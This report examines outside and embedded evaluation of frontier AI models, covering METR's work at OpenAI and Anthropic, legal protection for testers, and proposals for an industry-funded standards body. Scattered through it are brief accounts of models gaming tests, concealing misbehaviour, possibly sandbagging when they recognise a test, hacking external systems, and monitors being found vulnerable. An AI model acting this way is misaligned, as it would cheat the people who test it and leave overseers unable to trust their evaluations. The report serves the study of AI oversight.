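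OpenAI had noticed the cheating and the model's attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and had told METR about incidents inside the company. This reassured METR, which took it as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It is fairly weak evidence, because clumsy misbehaviour is easier to catch than subtle misbehaviour. METR warned that a later model that misbehaved less might only have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional test before release could not rule this out.

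OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

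The OpenAI system card links to METR's report and summarises it. The summary acknowledges the cheating and the unreliable measurement but leaves out all three estimates and OpenAI's right to block conclusions. It adds OpenAI's explanation that the model cheated partly because the company had trained it to be more persistent. A reader who relied on the summary would learn METR's verdict but not how uncertain the measurement was or who had approved the text.

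### What specialists from other fields can judge

Three SecureBio biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in total questioning GPT-5.5 by hand. They could tell whether an experimental plan was realistic, whether a refusal still gave away something useful, and whether an answer would help an expert more than a beginner, none of which requires having trained a model.

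OpenAI has similarly given a panel of biologists a version of the model that answers any request. The biologists tried scenarios of their own and rated how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Their scores are informed guesses, since experts can misjudge what a beginner would find difficult. A trial with beginners would give better evidence, but it would be slower and harder to run safely.

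Security testers have an advantage here because they can often check whether an attack works by running it. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and the model solved 19 of them.

Knowledge of fraud is more local. In a 2025 exercise run by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute built new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Someone who knows how people in Nairobi use their phones and banks is a better judge than an engineer in San Francisco of whether a scam would fool them. The exercise also needed people who knew the languages to check the scoring, because the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

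Recruits from these fields could ease a new overseer's staff shortage. The hypothetical overseer in the first section needed 36 evaluators but could find only 30 willing machine-learning experts from outside the developers. If two of the six people on each team came from biology, security or fraud investigation, only 24 posts would need machine-learning experts, and the 30 outsiders would be enough. Some of the specialists could work part-time, since SecureBio's biologists averaged about seven hours each on their manual tests. The overseer would still have nobody with inside experience to read a developer's training logs.

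The specialists' advantage may shrink, though. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than every human expert on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests. Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and SecureBio's staff still found flaws in the model's judgement. But a biologist may need much longer to check advice beyond her knowledge.

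### Where that expertise stops

A biologist can recognise a dangerous answer but may not know why a model failed to give one. The model might have lacked the knowledge or a tool it needed, refused to answer, or recognised the test and deliberately done badly.

When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model refused so many steps of a protein-design test that the results supported few conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave SecureBio a railfree version as well as the version intended for launch. On one hazardous task, the launch version refused outright, while the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested. Even with more biologists, SecureBio would not have found this ability without the railfree version.

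The software around the model can also change the result. This software, called a harness, gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest amount tested, so that score was only a lower limit on what the model could do.

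Scores can be too high as well. METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. After human reviewers removed the successful attempts in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. To identify such attempts, a reviewer has to understand the task, the scoring software and the tricks models use.

Machine-learning engineers who don't work for the developer can test a model before its release, but even good ones may rely on the developer for advice. OpenAI gives testers guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex. This probably improves the tests, but testers still need enough experience to notice if the guidance leaves out a better method.

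Some experiments are also too large for most outsiders to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The company invited outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, explaining that the equipment and expertise were uncommon outside the big developers. That explanation is convenient for OpenAI, which kept control of the experiment. But the reviewers had several weeks, and some of their advice changed the final procedure. An overseer with a few experienced people could do the same kind of review without matching a developer's computing power.

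### Criticisms of testing by invitation

OpenAI calls its invited testers "third party" assessors. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, uses that term only for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones "second-party". The paper argues that policy discussions concentrate on companies' own staff and contractors and overlook people who test without an invitation. A developer can choose its contractors and write their terms, but it has much less control over an outsider who tests the public product.

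Testers who get only brief access just before a release can also miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier. Apollo, which itself tests models for developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access close to an employee's, as METR's evaluators now do at Anthropic.

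The developer keeps control even when testers stay longer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project due to begin in December 2026. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company. It has refused payment and plans to report which requests OpenAI turned down and how that affected its conclusions. Other testers could report the same information with little effort. They would not gain more access, but readers would know what the testers had been unable to check.

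Publishing a developer's refusals might also put some pressure on it to grant access. The terms of access still have to let evaluators follow up unexpected findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive agreements can prevent this, and that a developer's control over evaluators' notes can make the results less credible.

A model can still be insecure after its developer fixes every reported flaw. OpenAI says that before launching GPT-5.6, it dealt with everything the four private red teams found. But the British institute, which tested the same safeguards, found ways past the protections against cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. It expected further testing to find more.

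### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Someone who probes a model without an invitation may break the company's terms of service, lose the account they use for the research, or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over public-interest research that follows established rules for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension.

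Both promises depend on who decides whether research was in good faith. When the proposal appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher with an embarrassing result had little reassurance. Under the proposal, the company would not have sole discretion. Developers also reasonably worry that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, since the early stages of an attack can look much like a test. A new oversight body could help by registering researchers in advance and settling disputes about their conduct, which would not require a large technical staff.

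A company's promise also cannot protect a tester from prosecution or claims by third parties. In July 2026, Irregular was running security tests that should have been cut off from the internet. A configuration mistake left them connected, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including internet access, monitoring and when to stop a test. Irregular was an invited tester and reported the problem, but OpenAI could not have waived the website owner's legal claims. Protecting testers from such claims or from prosecution would need legislation, which should still require them to take reasonable care.

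Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation, done without company involvement, of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But this approach works only after release, and not for developers that keep their models private.

### Measuring who can test independently

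*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a framework for judging how much control evaluators really have. It separates control over a test's design from control over infrastructure, meaning computers, data, funding and access to models. It also covers the terms on which evaluators get those resources, whether the resources are good enough, and whether evaluators can choose, run, publish and continue their work without someone else's approval.

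The team applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers independently classified each project using public documents, then settled their disagreements.

| Control over design | Control over infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| External or shared | External | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
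| African-led | External | 3 | Partial |
| African-led | Partly African-led | 1 | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | 2 | High |
| African-led | None used | 2 | Only over their own critique or analysis |

Control over the design alone never produced more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical conclusions. Even the two most independent projects relied on limited resources, one on a grant and the other on volunteers.

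The team also examined the roles of ten AI safety institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers to designing tests, but the published records never show it running a model. They do not show Canada running one either, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen its role, but the documents do not show whether it did.

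Adan and colleagues have not yet applied their framework to third-party evaluators in rich countries, such as METR, but it fits the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol quite well. METR designed the tests and interpreted the results, while OpenAI controlled access to the model and could block some of the conclusions. By the framework's standard, METR was probably only partly independent. A legal right of access like the European AI Office's, together with a right to publish, would do more to make METR independent than hiring better testers would.

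## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol from outside OpenAI, using whatever the company supplied. At Anthropic, its staff began an assessment inside the company in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that six of them had access close to an employee's. People who do this are called embedded evaluators. They don't work for the developer and can see internal evidence that never reaches published papers, but they need the developer's permission to be there.

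### Where METR's people and money come from

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI. She left in 2022 to set up ARC Evals, the evaluation arm of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In December 2023 ARC Evals became METR, an independent non-profit based in Berkeley, California. It had about 35 employees by September 2026.

METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from AI companies, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The companies do give it free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the American centre's annual budget.

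Public overseers also rely on METR. METR says on its website that it is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR runs short of people, these bodies may lose some of their outside help too.

METR openly states that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). It also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the developers' staff. These are the conditions for cultural capture, and refusing a developer's money does not remove them.

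### Expertise or access?

In 2024 an Anthropic employee argued in an online forum that nobody outside the AI developers could yet carry out a strong audit of a developer. The employee thought a third-party audit was "a fabricated option" for the time being.

METR replied that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. It admitted that it was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. But some useful jobs needed little labour, such as commenting on a developer's evaluation plans or placing one METR employee inside the company to watch how it worked.

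Two small exercises in 2026 support METR's side of this argument. Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking some of its internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and the employee found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI then let another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spend three weeks attacking its monitoring system, and they also found vulnerabilities.

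The exercises don't show that METR could monitor the whole industry. The hypothetical overseer's 36 evaluators would outnumber METR's entire staff. While developers mostly denied evaluators access, that limited oversight more than staffing did, but if every developer granted access now, METR would have too few people to use it. When Anthropic announced its programme, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

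### The terms Anthropic announced

In a September 2026 essay urging the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic gave details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore read the private material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

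The six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article by 春夏冬 (2026) on a Japanese news site. Anthropic provides their computers and office space. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

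Anthropic also said that evaluators should have expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model fakes good behaviour. They must also be independent, meaning they should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

The ban on shares is clear and easy to check. It is stricter than the European rule for the scientific panel, which only requires members to declare their holdings. Operational independence is harder for any embedded evaluator to achieve. METR's team needs Anthropic's computers, offices, internal tools and permission to do its job. Some of this dependence is justified by security, since an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed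 they had reached nothing sensitive. Using Anthropic's computers reduces that risk, but it could also let Anthropic see what the evaluators are looking at.

Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR examined whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change came from AI itself. This matters to an overseer because a developer whose models help build their successors could produce dangerous abilities faster than outsiders can test for them.

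The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive the unreleased models for its own testing, so its assessment relies on Anthropic's records and what Anthropic's staff said about them.

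METR's main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the scores had risen in two periods:

Acceleration = rise in score per month since October 2025 ÷ rise per month from March 2024 to October 2025

This comparison was much better because Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most of its employees. METR could then place even models the company never released on the timeline, while an outsider would have had only the release dates.

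The main analysis gave an acceleration of 1.9, so that a year's work now brings nearly two years of earlier progress. Other reasonable choices gave quite different answers:

| Basis for the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

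The 95% interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks can't settle the matter. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, this means it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR called this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers had not agreed on a figure. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight.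 An employee who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the training run to finish.

### What the evaluators found by being inside

METR could compare the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

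In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These disagreements are fairly mild, but they concern something Anthropic had strong reasons to present cautiously. In September, the month after the report, its chief executive asked the industry to slow down, and by November the company was about to go public. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close to two the private estimate was. This is the best evidence so far that embedding evaluators produces information that testing a finished model does not.

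### The redactions

Readers can't check much of the work behind these findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It said the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

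Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is a serious one, because an investigation into whether AI development is moving too fast should not speed it up. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting almost any evidence on this subject, including evidence that would embarrass it, and only Anthropic and METR can tell which kind a given redaction hid.

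The redaction right in METR's report was also broader than the one Anthropic described in October. It covered "any non-public information", whereas the announced right covered only certain sensitive material. This is probably because the November report was written under an earlier agreement, or at least one that kept the earlier redaction rules. METR was nine weeks into its eleven-week assessment when Anthropic announced the new terms. On 1 September, during the assessment, METR (2026) published an evaluation of another Anthropic model under "an unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment", which let the company review and edit the text of the summary.

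If so, it would be unfair to say that Anthropic broke its October promise, and the next report on the subject will be a fairer test. But the new terms probably won't change much in a study like this one. Anthropic's October announcement gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material, and a study of how fast a company improves its models consists largely of such information. Even with only a narrow right to redact trade secrets, Anthropic could remove nearly the same evidence.

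Anthropic could improve the arrangement, with little harm to its competitive position, by letting METR give the full report to a public body that already handles developers' secrets, such as the British institute. Officials there could say whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions without publishing any of it. The KPMG affair showed that officials can leak, so Anthropic might reasonably want to limit how many of them read the report.

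Midway through the work, Anthropic also used its control to withdraw a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Still, the check would have been one of the more direct ways to see whether Anthropic, which had called for a slowdown, was following its own advice.

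METR also disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. An inspector at the American audit board would have had to stay out of matters affecting the firm during such talks. METR's remedy was weaker, but recusal would have removed a large part of such a small team. The offer also shows that Anthropic competes directly to hire the people who examine it. The studies of credit-rating analysts and patent examiners found leniency in this situation, before anyone had changed jobs.

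### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements differ a good deal from one another:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
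| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must approve which employees they talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
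| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it gets. METR can examine versions of the model saved during this stage and records of the model's behaviour. METR has also agreed in outline to assess how OpenAI monitors its models.

None of this gives evaluators the access an employee has. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with staff mattered because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. An employee might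 mention an experiment that the evaluator didn't know to ask about.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing anything an employee tells it in such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). There is a case for this rule, because an employee can be wrong about another team's work and a formal statement puts the company on record. But it also gives OpenAI a chance to suppress inconvenient information. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm a point and explain how this limited its conclusions. The agreement also prevents OpenAI from asking for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

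OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's lead for this work, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging its safety claims. Her claim is plausible for a narrow question, since Apollo does not need to read everyone's messages to find out whether a particular monitor catches a misbehaving model. Broad access is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

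OpenAI's arrangements look better than those METR had at Anthropic before October in two respects. First, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers will see what the managers removed. Transluce's staff can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Second, OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

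Of the four, Goodfire is the least like an overseer. It will publish some findings, but its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the job resembles contract work, and also passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, the refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but OpenAI is still its client and may one day make another offer.

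### Are they like resident bank examiners?

Amodei's essay pointed to banking as a precedent, because bank supervisors sometimes work alongside the bank's employees. American regulators do station examiners full-time at the largest banks. The physical arrangement is similar to METR's at Anthropic, but little else about it is:

| | Resident bank examiner | METR evaluator at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
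| Employer | Bank regulator | Non-profit funded by donors |
| Right to be there | Law | Agreement with Anthropic |
| If the company refuses information | The regulator can compel it | METR can object |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the regulator | None |
| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, apart from redactions |

METR has an advantage over bank examiners only in the last row. Anyone can read METR's view that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold, while a bank's customers rarely learn what its examiners thought of it.

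Bank examiners became deferential even though they had legal power. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what went wrong with its supervision. In his 2009 report, he wrote that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up, and that their habit of seeking consensus weakened their findings. He recommended hiring more independent-minded people and encouraging them to disagree.

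The New York Fed hired new specialists after the crisis, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it stationed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. It dismissed her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings. In one, supervisors who had privately doubted a Goldman deal raised their concerns only gently with the bank. In another, a superior pressed Segarra to soften her finding that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit. The recordings come from one team at one bank and can't show how common such behaviour was, but they fit what Beim had found across the New York Fed.

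Regulators have tried several remedies. They rotate senior examiners between banks every few years so that nobody spends a career with the same managers. Federal law requires senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. The Federal Reserve moved the main decisions about the largest banks from New York to a committee run from Washington, whose members don't share an office with the bankers.

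The last of these would suit METR best. Its embedded staff could collect the evidence while colleagues who had never worked at Anthropic decided which redactions to contest and how severe the public conclusions should be. Rotating evaluators between Anthropic and OpenAI would be more awkward, because each company might object to someone who had just spent months reading its rival's training records. METR would also lose some of its inside knowledge each time an evaluator moved.

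### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges published the harshest critique of the plan on 16 September 2026, a month before the terms came out. Gyges considers the personal ties between METR's evaluators and Anthropic's staff the most serious problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed auditors' rules. METR could respond by hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, as Gyges suggests. The review would cost little, and it would replace a general statement about social ties with details of which evaluators have them and with whom.

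Gyges also links METR's funding to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, and it funded the organisation from which METR emerged. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of the total, which is not enough to control METR but is a good reason to publish the donors' holdings in AI companies.

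The free tokens seem to matter less than Gyges thinks. They are worth real money, as Gyges points out, but METR uses them for its evaluations and would otherwise have to buy them from the same companies. An independent fund could pay for them and remove the problem.

The staffing figures support Gyges. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 28 person-weeks, at a company with some 5,300 employees. INPO's review of a single nuclear site takes roughly 100 to 120 person-weeks if its whole team works throughout. METR's question was much narrower than INPO's, and evaluators, like auditors, can learn a lot from a sample. But a team of this size can't be expected to notice most of what goes wrong at Anthropic.

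METR's published record, which includes both approval and objections, is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In October 2025, METR (2025) found the redactions in an Anthropic report justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the rigour of the argument and said that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In November 2026, METR openly complained about redactions while noting that such criticism could jeopardise its future access.

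METR has also been more modest about its role than Amodei was. It said in 2024 that it did not want people to believe that it had official oversight relationships with all the developers and that it would warn the public of anything concerning. Gyges devotes much of the essay to attacking the comparison with bank regulators, and is right on that point.

Yet METR's account of an earlier project supports part of the charge. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents. METR considered it an improvement on earlier deals that none of them had the right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any company could have pulled out silently before approving the use of its private information. METR says its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It set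 a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Each of these choices is defensible for a pilot that depended on four volunteers. Together they are a mild version of what Beim described at the New York Fed, and METR had less reason to feel secure than a bank examiner does. The restraint on comparisons may be the most harmful, because comparing companies can expose what one of them has left out.

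Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers. In her view, the science of how people might lose control of AI is immature, there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She wants the evidence made public so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards. A financial auditor can keep a client's files private because everyone knows what the audit was supposed to check. METR had no such standard to apply at Anthropic, so the redacted evidence is a bigger loss than it would be in an ordinary audit.

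Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. METR's record doesn't show whether Anthropic would, because METR's past criticism was never harsh enough to make Anthropic want to remove it. A fixed-term contract could reduce the risk without waiting for a law. Anthropic could still end the contract early, but it would first have to give public notice and a reason, and METR could publish what it had found up to that day.

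## Proposals for an industry-funded standards body and outside auditors

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic with the company's permission, and donors fund their work. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much larger oversight body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The developers would pay most of its costs, and it could eventually keep a model off the American market.

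### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wants the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI, possibly as a self-regulatory organisation. Such an organisation makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, usually under a government agency. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. It would test these models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

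At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, the same period as in President Trump's June order. Thirty days is longer than most outside testers get now, though METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This requirement could apply to foreign models and to models anyone can download. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

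Hassabis thought the race between developers was moving faster than anyone's understanding of the technology. A technical body could keep up by revising its tests, perhaps every three months. He told Axios that the June crackdown on Anthropic's models had been "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A developer that has to pass an agreed test at least knows beforehand what the government expects. He wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would open before the end of the year.

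Other technology leaders mostly welcomed the idea. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive among its supporters and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for an agency more like the FAA, with the power to block unsafe models. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Hassabis sets no date for that step and does not say who would decide whether the tests had proved reliable.

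Within days, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it went no further.

### What industry money could buy

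Hassabis writes that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The public bodies' difficulty in offering competitive pay supports his view, as does the example of INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, which can match industry salaries.

Better pay could also let the body set strict conflict-of-interest rules and still fill its posts. In the invented example from the first section, only 5% of the 900 insiders were willing to join. Suppose that market salaries raised this to 20%, or 180 people. If a fifth of them passed the conflict rules, the body could choose from 36 insiders and 30 outsiders for its 36 posts. It could then tighten the rules until only six of the 180 passed, about 3%, and still fill every post. At the old salaries, about 13% of the willing insiders had to pass.

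Nobody has measured how many insiders would join an industry-funded body. The conflict rules would probably forbid staff from holding developers' shares, and a salary can't easily match the chance of a large gain on those shares. Some recruits to the British institute gave up much higher pay because they wanted to work for the public, and a body funded by their former employers might appeal to them less.

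### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. It grew out of the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers regulate their own members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Senate committee behind the act argued that the SEC would otherwise need many more staff and branch offices to supervise thousands of small dealers. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act the next year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

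FINRA is a non-profit organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law (FINRA, 2026). The SEC supervises it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so a firm can't avoid an examination by leaving.

According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has between 22 and 25 members. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten, and members of the public have the other 11 to 14. The public's large share of seats goes back to 1996, when the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and that the market's dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. The settlement required substantial public representation on the board.

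In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that majority. Industry members would outnumber public members by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest permitted board would have seven industry members and five public ones. FINRA argues that it no longer has the conflict behind the 1996 case, because NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It also points out that professional staff, not the board, decide whom to discipline.

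These are reasonable arguments about individual cases, but the board still controls budgets and senior appointments. Under the plan, industry members could also hold a majority on the committee for regulatory policy. The request shows how easily an AI body could lose its independent majority. If Congress wrote that majority into law, as it did with the audit board's lay majority, the body could not ask a friendly agency to remove it.

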